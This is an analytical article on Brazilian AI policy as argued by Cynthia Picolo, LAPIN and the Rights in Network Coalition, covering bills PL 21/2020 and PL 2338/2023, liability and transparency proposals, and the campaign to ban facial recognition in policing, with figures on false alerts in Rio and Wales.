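# Cynthia Picolo and LAPIN on AI regulation and facial recognition in Brazil

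## Picolo, LAPIN and Brazil's first AI proposals, 2020 to 2022

Cynthia Picolo is a Brazilian lawyer who directs the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet, LAPIN), a non-profit organisation in Brasília that researches digital policy and takes its conclusions to lawmakers. She and LAPIN have argued for a binding Brazilian law on artificial intelligence (AI) that would impose duties on companies and public bodies and ban some uses, including facial recognition in policing. Bills for a general AI law have been before Congress since 2019. The first to pass either chamber was PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). It consisted mostly of principles, and many of Picolo and LAPIN's later proposals began as objections to it.

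### Picolo and her organisation

Before working on AI policy, Picolo was a corporate lawyer between 2012 and 2014 in the international department of Indústrias Romi, a manufacturer in the state of São Paulo. She took several courses in data protection in 2020 and 2021. Her committee work on AI began in 2021 and has included a seat on the AI study committee of Brazil's technical standards association.

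Picolo's title varies across official and private documents. In June 2022 she signed e-mails to the Senate as "Diretora". In August 2023 she signed LAPIN's *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br* as executive director and legal representative. The letter asked the committee that steers Brazil's internet to let LAPIN vote in its elections. Two months later the Senate listed her as "Diretora-Presidente" among the speakers at a hearing. LAPIN's letter is the better source for its own posts, so "executive director" is the safer title for 2023.

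LAPIN's founding date is less certain. A co-founder's entry on the website of VUB, a Brussels university, gives 2020 (*Laboratorio de Políticas Públicas e Internet*). But an undated Internet Society biography, *Bruna Santos*, describes her as coordinator of a "Research Lab on Public Policies and Internet (LAPIN)" and mentions her recent work on the draft data protection bill, which became law in August 2018 as the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD). This does not prove that LAPIN existed by then, because the reference to the draft may have been out of date. Most likely, a research group was already using the name by about 2018 and became a formal organisation in 2020.

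Researchers, lawyers, engineers and people from government and business take part in LAPIN's work, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet*. In the 2023 letter, LAPIN called itself an independent centre and a non-profit association. It named no funders there, so the letter offers no evidence of its independence beyond that description.

LAPIN also belongs to the Rights in Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), which had 51 members in 2022, including consumer associations, community radio stations and a hacker club. Several members had worked on Brazil's 2014 internet law and on the LGPD. Picolo and André Fernandes, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, were the contacts for the coalition's AI working group. She therefore sent the Senate some texts on behalf of the whole coalition and others on behalf of LAPIN alone, and their positions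 sometimes differ.

### Two tracks: a strategy and a bill

A federal bill in Brazil must pass both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. It starts in one chamber, where committees study it and a rapporteur, the member who reports on it, may propose a complete replacement text. If that chamber passes the bill, the other can reject it, which ends it, or approve it unchanged, which sends it to the president to sign or veto. The second chamber can also amend the bill, and the first then decides whether to accept the amendments. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each chamber. Under an urgency procedure, a chamber can take a bill to the floor before its committees finish.

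The federal government meanwhile worked on a strategy, which needed no vote in Congress. Cetic.br, a Brazilian internet research centre, reported that Marcos Pontes, then the science minister, promoted a public consultation on the strategy at an event where officials also signed an agreement on new AI research centres. The ministry published the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) in April 2021. Three of its nine themes cut across the rest: legislation and ethical use, governance, and international matters. The other six are education, the workforce, research and entrepreneurship, industry, government, and public security. As a policy document, EBIA put no legal duties on companies.

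LAPIN is documented as a participant in EBIA. Picolo co-coordinated the ministry's working group on public security and was a member of the one on legislation, and Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira* describes a LAPIN co-founder as an adviser to the strategy. LAPIN's best-documented criticism from these years concerns the bill.

### PL 21/2020 and the case against it

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. He argued that AI was spreading so widely that Congress had to legislate on the associated rights and duties. Deputy Luísa Canziani, the rapporteur, wrote a replacement text, and the Chamber passed the bill under urgency on 29 September 2021. LAPIN had published a technical note on the replacement text the day before, so deputies had little time to read the note.

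The text that went to the Senate defined AI, listed principles and gave public authorities guidelines for any rules they might write later. It also allowed developers to train AI on copyrighted texts and databases, provided this did not affect the owner's normal use of the work. Coalizão Direitos na Rede liked that clause and wanted it to cover images too. Its main complaint, in *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (2022), was that the bill imposed no specific obligations and no penalties. Without obligations, a regulator would have nothing to inspect and no real powers. For example, a principle of non-discrimination would not by itself require an employer to test a recruitment program for bias or show anyone the results.

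One missing duty was the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the risks an AI system poses to people and of the measures taken against them. The coalition recommended one at five points:

- when design begins
- when development ends
- after any substantial change
- before an organisation buys or uses the system
- at regular intervals afterwards

The coalition wanted outsiders involved, especially people from marginalised groups, because it feared that companies would otherwise turn the exercise into technocratic paperwork. The bill also contained no bans. The coalition asked for bans on facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing (using past crime data to forecast crime), autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring, and for a regulator that could add to the list.

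Suppose a bank's automated scoring system confuses a woman with a debtor of the same name. The bank refuses her a loan, and she loses the deposit she has paid on a flat. Under fault-based liability, she must prove her loss, that the refusal caused it, and that the bank or the developer was careless, for example by skipping a test or ignoring earlier complaints about mixed-up names. The evidence of carelessness is in the company's files. Under Article 6 of PL 21/2020, authorities were to base liability rules on fault and consider how companies could show compliance through "reasonable efforts" in line with good market practice. A bank that had bought a reputable product and tested it in the usual way might well win, and the woman would bear the loss.

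Under strict liability, carelessness drops out of the case. She still has to prove the loss and its cause, and she has to show that the refusal was a mistake, since nobody has a right to a loan. But the bank cannot escape by proving that it took care. (The coalition muddied this point when it objected that a fault rule makes the consumer prove the damage. A victim has to do that under either rule.)

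Her claim against the bank would probably have survived the bill, though. Brazil's 1990 consumer code already makes suppliers strictly liable for defective services, and Article 6 applied only where no other law provided differently. The coalition accepted that consumer law would still govern consumer cases, but it worried that a badly drafted AI law could weaken the existing rules and that fault-based liability would become the norm in all other cases. Those would include the case of a job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects, since the applicant is not the employer's customer.

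*Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (Picolo, Buarque and colleagues, 2022) noted that Bismarck and Canziani had both spoken of a framework of principles at public hearings. Much of the supporters' reasoning for a light law is in Article 6. It told authorities to regulate in proportion to the concrete risks of each system, and to weigh those risks against the system's benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. The comparison with systems without AI has some merit, because loan officers can be prejudiced too, and a rule that burdens only the software may push a bank back to a worse human process. Fault-based liability is also consistent with a light law, because a small firm that follows recognised standards can expect not to pay for errors that nobody could have foreseen.

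Even some critics of PL 21/2020 accepted part of the argument for a light law. IP.rec and CEPI, a research centre at the FGV law school in São Paulo, saw no insoluble conflict between the bill and existing laws, and warned Congress against passing a law merely to have one. But their *Contribuição conjunta à Comissão de Juristas* (2022) also rejected fault-based liability in every case and called for developers to prove benefits such as speed and efficiency instead of presuming them. The weak point in the light-law argument is that authorities cannot weigh concrete risks without data on how systems fail, and the bill did not require anyone to collect that data.

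### The jurists' commission

On 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of 18 legal experts to draft a replacement for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission took office at a separate first meeting, whose transcript the Senate published, but some accounts confuse the two events and give 17 February as the date of its installation.

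The commission held public hearings and an international seminar. For one hearing's panel at the Senado Federal, it invited speakers from the banking federation, the technology industry, the national confederation of industry and a children's rights institute. It also published in full every written contribution it received. ITS Rio counted 102 of them in its *Requerimento de transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023*, a later request for similar openness.

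Picolo sent two of those contributions on 30 June 2022, the coalition's in the morning and LAPIN's in the evening. LAPIN began its contribution by complaining about the commission, citing doubts about its diversity and the short time it had for the work.

Picolo and colleagues then based their argument on the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. They distinguished risk, whose probability can be calculated, from uncertainty, which can't be measured. Precaution applies when there is too little data to establish a danger, whereas prevention addresses dangers already evident in the data. They thought the available methods for estimating AI's risks were inadequate, so they wanted safeguards before harm occurred, reasoning that compensation after a catastrophe is of little use.

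They described three versions of precaution. In the weak version, a plausible reason to expect harm can justify regulation, with an emphasis on gathering data to support it. The moderate version requires active steps to reduce the uncertainty and defines which risks are acceptable. In the strong version, whoever wants to use a system must first resolve the doubts about its safety, and uncertainty alone can justify a ban. They classed the European Union's draft AI Act as moderate and told Brazilian legislators that either the moderate or the strong version would be enough.

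That leaves a wide gap, since the strong version could stop a harmless product just because its maker could not yet prove it harmless. They also suggested reading "catastrophic" as "irreparable" in the Brazilian debate. That reading makes the argument much stronger for uses that could put an innocent person in jail for weeks, which no court can give back, than for uses that could cost someone a deposit, which a court can order repaid.

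LAPIN was more concrete on transparency. Source code means little to most people, Picolo and colleagues argued, while an auditor checking a facial recognition system may need both the code and the training data. What a company must disclose should therefore depend on who is asking and why. They proposed four channels:

- a public register of AI systems
- impact reports, published without confidential business information
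- explanations that the people affected can understand and use to contest a decision
- deeper access for regulators, researchers and civil society, including audits

The woman in the bank example would benefit most from the third. LAPIN's list of useful information included whether changing a single factor would have changed the decision, which could reveal that another person's debt had led to her application being rejected. For the fourth, LAPIN pointed to COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Outside investigators, not its makers, found that it wrongly labelled black people as high-risk far more often than white people.

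On liability, the two texts Picolo sent differ in emphasis. The coalition rejected fault as the general rule for AI, while LAPIN stressed how hard it was to fit AI into either traditional regime, fault-based or strict liability.

The commission delivered its report on 6 December 2022, and Senado Federal (2022) recorded the end of its work two days later. The jurists' proposals differed greatly from the Chamber's bill. In Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), they argued that Brazil did not have to choose between protecting rights and economic development. They proposed rights for everyone affected by AI, with duties that increase with risk. They also devoted a section to impact assessments and proposed a public database of them.

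Their liability rule also depended on risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. For other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved it had taken care. If the law classed credit scoring as high-risk, whether the bank had been careless would not matter to the woman's claim. Otherwise, the bank would have to produce records showing that it had taken care.

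All this is close to what the coalition and LAPIN had asked for, but it is hard to attribute any of it to them in particular, because other groups made many of the same requests and the European draft already offered a model for setting duties according to risk.

The coalition got less of what it wanted on bans. The jurists proposed prohibiting social scoring and systems that induce people to harm themselves, but they did not propose an outright ban on continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. They cited "multiple contributions" on its dangers, but would have allowed it only if Congress passed a specific federal law that met conditions set out in the draft. Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023 with this provision intact.

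## What Picolo and LAPIN asked of the new AI bill in 2023

Pacheco's bill contained much of what the coalition had found lacking in PL 21/2020, including specific duties, a regulator and penalties. The coalition published a letter supporting the bill in June 2023. In August it published a technical note in which Picolo and two LAPIN colleagues proposed new wording for many of the bill's articles. In October Picolo took some of the same requests to the Senate.

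### Rights for everyone, duties by risk

PL 2338/2023 kept the jurists' combination of rights for everyone affected by AI and duties that rise with risk.

Under the English text of the bill, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), people could find out that they were dealing with an AI system and ask why it had reached a decision. The answer had to be free and come within fifteen days, which could be extended once by another fifteen. People could also contest a decision and ask for a human to review it, but only if it had legal effects or significantly affected their interests. A human had to make the final decision if the impact would be hard to reverse or if someone's life or physical safety was at risk. The bill also included rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination.

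The duties depended on a system's risk classification. Before putting a system on the market, its provider had to assess the risk and keep a record of the assessment, and the regulator could overrule the result. The bill banned a few uses, such as exploiting a person's age or disability to induce harmful behaviour. It classed fourteen purposes as high-risk, including hiring, credit rating, medical diagnosis, the work of the courts and decisions about welfare benefits. All other uses carried only general duties, such as transparency and security.

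For a high-risk system, AGORA's text requires technical documentation, automatic logs, accuracy tests, checks for data bias and human supervisors who can override or stop the system. It also requires an algorithmic impact assessment by people with functional independence, who must update it throughout the system's life. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, and a company's fine would be capped at 2% of its Brazilian revenue. Because credit rating was on the high-risk list, the bank that confused a woman with a debtor of the same name would be strictly liable for her loss.

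### An independent regulator with the power to audit

Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) wrote the August note for the coalition. (Azevedo is Picolo, listed under her full surname.) They called the bill an undeniable advance and particularly welcomed that its rights covered every system, whatever its risk. They proposed bans on facial recognition in policing and several other uses, and most of their other amendments were meant to make the bill's promises enforceable.

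Article 7 of the bill would give people information before "contracting or using" a system. But a loan applicant does neither, because the bank contracts and uses the scoring program. Azevedo and colleagues therefore wanted the duty to inform to apply whenever a system processed someone's personal data. They also warned against companies hiding important facts by publishing too much information.

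Their larger concern was the regulator. The bill let the federal executive choose the authority and did not guarantee its independence, even though it would have to supervise ministries and other public bodies that might pressure it. The coalition asked for a legally separate agency with its own budget and secure terms for its directors, whose decisions could not be appealed to a minister. It would accept an expanded ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, if the ANPD received the necessary powers, money and expert staff. The version before the Senate in December 2024 made the ANPD the coordinator of a wider regulatory system, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deve votar regulamentação da IA nesta terça*.

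The bill also listed "auditability" as a principle but barely specified who could audit what. Azevedo and colleagues distinguished audits of an organisation's procedures, of the model and its training data, and of the results. They wanted the regulator to carry out audits regardless of trade secrecy, to order companies to hire outside auditors, and to give accredited research institutions access to audit data.

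Their draft wording is narrower than "regardless of trade secrecy" suggests. Auditors would still have to respect trade secrets unless the regulator had a well-founded suspicion of a violation and strictly needed the information. Accredited researchers would always have to respect them. This protects companies from speculative searches, but the regulator would need grounds for suspicion first. In one of the coalition's examples, ordinary users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software favoured white people over black people, and independent researchers later confirmed the bias. The users didn't need access to the code because they could compare results. People whose welfare claims are rejected usually can't do that, so published information is more important for public systems.

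### What a city would have to publish

Suppose a city buys a program that scores applications for a housing benefit and sends doubtful ones to an inspector. The bill would class the program as high-risk. Under the new article that Azevedo and colleagues proposed, the city would have to publish ten kinds of information on its website without being asked. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

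| Required information | What the city might publish |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | A model that learned from past claims and scores new ones by income, household size and address |
| Potential risks | It may flag honest applicants whose income varies from month to month |
| Supplier | The name of the software company |
| Public body that uses it | The city's social assistance department |
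| Method of purchase and price | A public tender and the value of the contract |
| Who has, or may get, access to personal data | The department, the supplier and a cloud storage company |
| Algorithmic impact assessment, if high-risk | The full assessment, including tests for bias |
| Energy use since the start of the system's life cycle | Electricity for training and for operation |
| Ways to contest its use | A form for requesting human review |
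| Anything that other laws require | Information due under the LGPD and the freedom of information law |

The coalition complained that the bill's transparency rules treated public bodies the same as companies. This was only partly fair, because Article 21 in AGORA's text already required public bodies to hold a consultation before using a high-risk system and to disclose the data, general logic and test results in that consultation. They also had to publish their preliminary risk assessments and stop using a system if they could not substantially reduce its risks.

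The new article would add the price, the supplier, the energy use and a list of who has access to the data. More importantly, it would make the whole impact assessment public, whereas the bill provided for publishing only the conclusions. A consultation takes place before the program is put into use, but an updated assessment could show, a year later, that the program was flagging too many people from one neighbourhood.

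In their explanation, Azevedo and colleagues said that a public body buying a secret commercial system should at least disclose its input and output variables and commission regular outside audits, but they left both requirements out of the draft article. The energy figure could also be difficult to get, because the city would have to ask the supplier for it, and a small city may not have the bargaining power to insist.

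### Energy and water

A separate article would extend environmental disclosure to private companies. Anyone who supplied or operated an AI system would have to document its use of energy, water and other resources, from design to the underlying infrastructure, and describe any efforts to reduce it. This duty would apply whatever the system's level of risk.

The note supported the proposal with two figures that Picolo repeated in the Senate. She said that training large AI models emits nearly five times as much carbon dioxide as an average car does over its lifetime. She also said that a data centre under construction in Uruguay would use up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, equal to the daily drinking water consumption of 55,000 people.

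Both figures come from press articles, and Azevedo and colleagues stated them more firmly than the headlines they cited. The car comparison is from Karen Hao's 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review*, whose title is about what a single model *can* emit. The coalition extended the comparison to large models in general and then to the generative systems of 2023, which came after the article. The water figure is from an article by Camila Méndez in the Uruguayan newspaper *la diaria*, whose headline gives it as a maximum that the centre *could* use. The centre had not yet been built, so the figure was a projection. Neither figure is a sound estimate of what AI typically consumes.

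The case for disclosure doesn't depend on either figure, though. A better reason to make companies publish their consumption is that, as the coalition conceded, the available information was too poor to show how large AI's environmental impact was.

### Generative AI

The jurists delivered their draft a week after the release of ChatGPT, and the bill contained little about systems that generate text and images. It required providers of general-purpose systems to state the intended uses in their risk assessments, but it had no chapter on generative AI.

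Azevedo and colleagues listed ten problems with these systems, including disinformation, racist and sexist output, leaks of personal data, help with cyberattacks and the use of traditional peoples' knowledge without credit or payment. Their firmest request was that regulators and research centres have access to training data. Researchers could then look for the sources of discriminatory output and find out whose work a company was profiting from. The coalition was more tentative about watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated. It thought a legal duty to use them was worth considering but acknowledged that people could get around them.

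In 2022 the coalition had supported a broad permission to train AI on copyrighted works. By August 2023 it treated profits from such works as a harm to investigate, and it asked for an exemption from copyright payments only for non-profit research. It did not explain the change, but image generators had become widely available in the meantime.

The note also covered the people who label training data and screen violent content for low pay. Under its proposal, developers would have to report how many of these workers they employed, the workers' tasks, conditions, pay, gender and location, and which intermediary they were employed through. The coalition thought rules on the work itself probably belonged in a separate law.

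### Who pays for harm

Azevedo and colleagues preferred the new bill's approach to civil liability to that of PL 21/2020 but doubted that the bill should change the existing rules at all. The bill kept the jurists' split between strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. The coalition objected that this still made fault the general rule. Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability on anyone whose normal activity creates risks for others, and a judge can apply that clause case by case. A fixed list of high-risk uses might therefore leave some victims worse off than before.

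This objection is weaker in the most familiar cases, because the high-risk list covered hiring and credit, and Article 29 left the consumer code in force. A victim would be worse off only if the system was not on the list, no consumer relationship existed and a judge would otherwise have applied the Civil Code's risk clause.

The coalition had a better point about the words "to the extent of their participation". Under that wording, each company would be strictly liable only for its own share of the damage. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program would not have to prove carelessness, but she might have to work out, perhaps with an expert's help, how much of the error came from the developer's model and how much from the employer's settings. The coalition did not propose replacement wording for this phrase.

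### Picolo's testimony in October

On 26 October 2023 Picolo spoke by video to the Senate's temporary committee on AI. She went further than the August note on two subjects, according to Senado Federal's *11ª* (2023), the transcript of the hearing.

On the environment, she asked for the regulator to have the power to limit the natural resources that AI systems consume, arguing that disclosure alone would leave it handling paperwork. The regulator would consult technical experts and civil society before setting limits. She also wanted a map of data centres to help auditors. A limit is a much stronger measure than a reporting duty, but disclosure would have to come first, because setting a limit requires reliable data that the coalition had said did not exist.

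On labour, Picolo cited a new official survey that counted 1.5 million Brazilians working through digital platforms and apps in 2022. Uber's software, for example, rates drivers and assigns their rides. She wanted workers to know the criteria such software uses and to help set them, perhaps through a council. The bill already classified software that distributes tasks or evaluates workers as high-risk, which would require testing and an impact assessment, but it did not guarantee workers a part in designing the system.

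Picolo said that Brazil had more than 800,000 Indigenous people and about 274 Indigenous languages, and that AI that ignored them could contribute to their erasure. The August note had proposed a principle of protecting cultural diversity. In the Senate, Picolo called for mechanisms to protect it but did not name any.

She was clearer about regulators, arguing that health, banking and telecommunications authorities know their sectors best and should keep their powers, but that a central body should coordinate them so that companies and the public don't face conflicting rules. Senado Federal also recorded her saying that LAPIN was supporting UNESCO's readiness assessment, a study of how well prepared Brazil is to govern AI. She said this work had already found fragmentation among Brazilian institutions.

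Marcos Pontes, by then a senator and chairing most of the session, drew a different conclusion from the use of AI in every sector. He doubted that a single agency could regulate it and suggested a council of existing regulators. The two proposals overlap, and the bill itself provided for a permanent forum between the central authority and the sector regulators, but the proposals differ on independence. Pontes mentioned possibly placing the council in the GSI, the presidency's security office, which would be hard to reconcile with the coalition's demand for a regulator free of the executive.

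Picolo ended by arguing that a law had to contain more than principles. It also had to specify how people would exercise their rights and who would be responsible for harm. She replied to those who wanted the law to promote opportunities that this was mainly a job for public policy, such as the national AI strategy. She added that the bill already provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision.

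### The objections at the same hearing

Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, a competition and consumer research institute, accepted regulating by risk but objected that the bill attached the same rights to every system, whatever its risk, and did not explain how to adapt them. She was right about the rights to information and explanation, which people could in principle demand from a music recommendation service as well as from a bank. But she overlooked that the rights to contest a decision and request human review applied only when the effects were significant.

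Picolo's testimony did not address this objection. Estela Aranha of the justice ministry gave the best reply at the hearing. According to Senado Federal, she argued that rights are general by nature, while the effort needed to honour them can vary with the system's impact. She added that European data protection law already guaranteed several of these rights, so the EU's AI Act did not need to create them, whereas Brazil had no equivalent. The coalition praised the universal rights but did little to settle how they would work in trivial cases. Its draft right to "sufficient, proportionate and adequate" information suggests an answer like Aranha's, but its broader Article 7 would have increased the number of trivial cases.

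Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, spoke right after Picolo. She felt that the bill was motivated by fear and a wish to punish. In her view, proper risk regulation starts with identifying risks and collecting and analysing data, and only then moves to legislation. She wanted public bodies to use AI on a massive scale, and gave the example of a prisoner who stays in jail past the release date because nobody has processed the file, which software could prevent.

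Picolo made no closing remarks, so she did not answer. Part of the answer is in the bill, which did not stop courts from using software labelled high-risk and required the impact assessment to record benefits as well as risks. LAPIN's precautionary argument of 2022 also serves as a reply on method. But neither the note nor the testimony measured how common the harms were or what compliance would cost. Bliacheriene was also right that some entries on the high-risk list were too broad. The list covered "applications in the area of health", which could include a program that only sorts appointments. The regulator could add uses to the list, but Article 18 did not expressly let it remove any.

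Senator Izalci Lucas thought Brazil was legislating too early. He said the country liked to regulate everything, and that no one yet knew what AI was or would become. He would have put education first. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, asked whether it might be better to continue the debate and wait for damage to occur.

This is the objection that Picolo and the note answer best. Their examples of poorly paid data workers and drivers managed by algorithms concerned existing practices, which Congress could study without predicting how the technology would develop. The bill also left many details to a regulator that could revise its rules faster than Congress can amend a law. The risk of choosing the wrong duties at the start remains. Lucas had not rejected regulation altogether, and he finished by saying that Congress should neither regulate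 too much nor leave AI without rules.

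## The case for banning facial recognition in policing

The August 2023 note called on Congress to impose stricter duties on most risky uses of AI, but to ban facial recognition in policing. It argued that no set of duties would be enough for police use. Some of its reasons concern errors, which better software might reduce, but others would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

### How a face becomes an alert

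A police system compares video from the street with a database of photographs, usually of wanted or missing people. The software finds the faces in each frame, measures their features and compares the measurements with those of every face in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the police have chosen, the system raises an alert.

Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Reconhecimento Facial*, described what happens after an alert in Rio de Janeiro, where they work for the military police. An operator checks the alert and sends nearby officers the person's name, warrant number and a description of clothes, tattoos or a beard. The officers look for the person, ask for identification and check whether there is a warrant. If there is, they take the person to a police station. If they have stopped the wrong person, they must release that person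 at once.

Rio's police set the similarity threshold at 77%. The figure measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person. A higher threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones.

Identification means searching for one face among many. Verification compares a face with a single stored picture, for example when a bank's app checks that a customer owns the account. A customer rejected by the app knows it and can try again, but a passer-by usually doesn't know that a camera is checking her face, and finds out about a mistake when the police stop her. The coalition's proposed ban covered identification for public security, so it would still have allowed the bank's app.

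### LAPIN's research and the campaign

In 2021 LAPIN published *Vigilância Automatizada* (Automated Surveillance), a report on facial recognition in Brazilian public administration. Moreira (2022) cited it in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* to describe how the technology spread. Manufacturers donated systems or supplied them under cooperation agreements, and these free arrangements later turned into contracts worth millions of reais. LAPIN also helped write a guide for cities on data protection and buying surveillance technology, according to Devex's *Biometric technologies in public*.

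By March 2022 LAPIN had gone beyond asking for careful purchasing and signed the open letter of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira (Get My Face Out of Your Sights), a campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. The coalition sent the letter to the jurists' commission that June.

In 2024, LAPIN and CESeC, a Rio research centre on policing, published *Vigilância por lentes opacas* (Surveillance Through Opaque Lenses), LAPIN's largest study of the subject. The study scored the transparency of 50 projects across Brazil's five regions, based on what agencies published on their own initiative and how they answered requests for information.

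Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* reported that more than 70% of facial recognition projects gave no information about how the agency had acquired the system, and about 80% had no impact report. Four in five agencies did not say how many people they had arrested using the technology. Bahia reported 1,750 arrests in six years, more than half of them over minor matters such as theft or unpaid child support. Most agencies provided nothing when asked about false positives, and some called the figures confidential.

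LAPIN and CESeC concluded that Brazil should ban the technology, but their results don't justify a ban. They measured how open agencies were, and a secretive agency may have an accurate system. The obvious remedy for secrecy is disclosure. The study does undermine any assurance that errors are rare, since most agencies would not supply the numbers to support it. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024) reports that operators in Rio's 2019 pilot immediately discarded false positives. That protects the privacy of people the system misidentified, but nobody can calculate the error rate unless somebody keeps a count.

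Part of the problem is that the LGPD exempts data processing done only for public security and leaves it to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when that chapter appeared.

Picolo co-wrote the 2023 note but does not appear to have published a case for the ban under her name alone, so her own views are hard to separate from these collective texts. The argument is best credited to the coalition, with Picolo as one of its drafters.

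### The argument of the 2023 note

Azevedo and colleagues began with racial differences in error rates, citing a 2018 study in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. Ferreira and colleagues give its best-known figures, an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But the programs were classifying gender, not searching a database for a match, so 34.7% is not an error rate for police alerts. The study is a good reason to test police systems on different groups, but it is weak evidence of how any particular system would perform.

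The coalition's point about databases would hold even if the software were perfect. If the police have pursued black people more than others, black people will be over-represented among wanted people, and officers using accurate cameras will go after them more often. The resulting arrests add to the records that later systems use.

The most quoted Brazilian statistic, which seems to support this, is based on only 42 arrests. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reported that CESeC found 184 arrests through facial recognition in 2019, and that over 90% of those arrested were black. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* reports that in CESeC's data for March to October, race was available for only 42 of 151 arrests, and 38 of those 42 people (90.5%) were black. Black people already made up 66.7% of Brazil's prisoners that year. To find out how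 much the cameras added to this disparity, researchers would have to compare the people arrested with everyone wanted in the same cities.

Azevedo and colleagues also worried about people the police aren't looking for. They argued that constant surveillance without cause would make people afraid to join demonstrations, and that the bill could allow police to store images indefinitely in case they became useful. The fear of demonstrating is plausible, because protesters can't see which database a camera is using. The note did not estimate how many people would be deterred.

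Defenders of the technology reply that trained officers supervise it and answer for mistakes. The coalition responded that supervision could not fix such a large capacity for discrimination, and that relying on it was incompatible with the bill's own precautionary principle. This is more an assertion than an argument, but some of the cases Moreira collected support the point better. In Rio in 2019, police took a woman to a station because the system had matched her with a convicted murderer who was already in prison. They released her only after relatives brought her documents. In Salvador, officers stopped a disabled man of 25 whom the cameras had misidentified as a robbery suspect. They did not arrest him, but his mother said that an officer pointed a gun at his head before they caught the mistake.

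### Article 15 and the coalition's replacement

Article 15 of the original bill kept the jurists' rule that continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces needed a specific federal law. A judge also had to authorise its use in connection with an individual criminal case, and the purpose had to be one of these:

- prosecuting a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years
- finding crime victims or missing people
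- dealing with a crime in progress

An official would have to review each match before anyone acted on it. Since the required federal law did not exist, Article 15 would have started as a prohibition that Congress could lift later.

The coalition wanted to remove that exception by banning all biometric identification for public security, in both live and recorded images. Article 15 would then have had no uses left to permit. The coalition also objected to including police uses in the bill's high-risk list, because that amounted to accepting them.

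The coalition also proposed banning AI that estimates whether someone will offend or reoffend, or that assesses a person's character or past criminal behaviour. Azevedo and colleagues argued that such systems learn from racist and inconsistent records, that no one had shown them to improve public safety, and that the law should punish people for what they do rather than who they are. Another proposed ban, on the "analytical study" of crimes relating to individuals, was too broad. The original bill used that phrase to mean searching large data sets for hidden patterns, but the coalition's wording dropped the explanation. The ban could have stopped the police from using AI to trace bank transfers in a fraud case. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover software that forecasts burglaries street by street without rating individuals.

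The ban on emotion recognition also applied outside policing. Azevedo and colleagues said there was no scientific basis for reading emotions from facial expressions alone, and they wanted to delete a clause that only required companies to tell people about such systems. A Brazilian court had already ruled against ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for using the technology on passengers.

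The note's legal objection to Article 15 is its weakest argument. Under Brazil's Constitution, police need a judge's written order to arrest someone, except when they catch the person in the act. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Article 15 would be unconstitutional from the outset because it required judicial authorisation even for a crime in progress. But Article 15 required that authorisation for using a surveillance system, so an officer who saw a robbery could still have arrested the robber without it. Similarly, police need a court order to tap a phone, but not to arrest someone they then catch committing a crime.

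The exception was impractical, though, because a robbery is over before a judge can authorise a face search, and there is no individual criminal case yet to connect the search with. It would have been useless unless judges gave permission in advance, and broad advance permission would have defeated its purpose. The clause was therefore badly drafted, but not unconstitutional. Some critics of the technology see value in judicial authorisation. In a report by CESeC and the federal public defenders' office, which The Brasilians covered, the researchers recommended requiring it before the results are used in investigations.

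### Why nine in ten alerts can be wrong

The note's most striking figure comes from Wales, where police tried live face scanning at more than a dozen public events. In one trial, the faces of innocent people set off more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts. That proportion covers only the faces that set off alerts, so it doesn't show how often the software was wrong across all the faces it scanned.

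The share of false alerts depends heavily on how rare wanted people are. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. That gives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 92% of the alerts are wrong. If 1,000 people were wanted, the same system would give 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 10% would be wrong.

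The Welsh figure is therefore a poor measure of the software's quality, but it does show how much checking mass scanning requires. At the same rates, a city that scanned a million faces a day would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, which people would have to catch. Rio's 2019 pilot suggests that this 0.1% false alert rate is a reasonable assumption. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* reports that the first phase captured 2,993,692 face images and produced 2,465 matches, or 0.082%, so the rate would have been below 0.1% even if every match had been wrong.

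Ferreira and colleagues provide much better data for 2024. They traced the outcomes of 1,312 alerts in central Rio, leaving out those for missing people.

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officers did not find the person | 753 | 57% |
| Officers made an arrest on a warrant | 248 | 19% |
| Officers stopped the person but found no warrant | 139 | 11% |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 106 | 8% |
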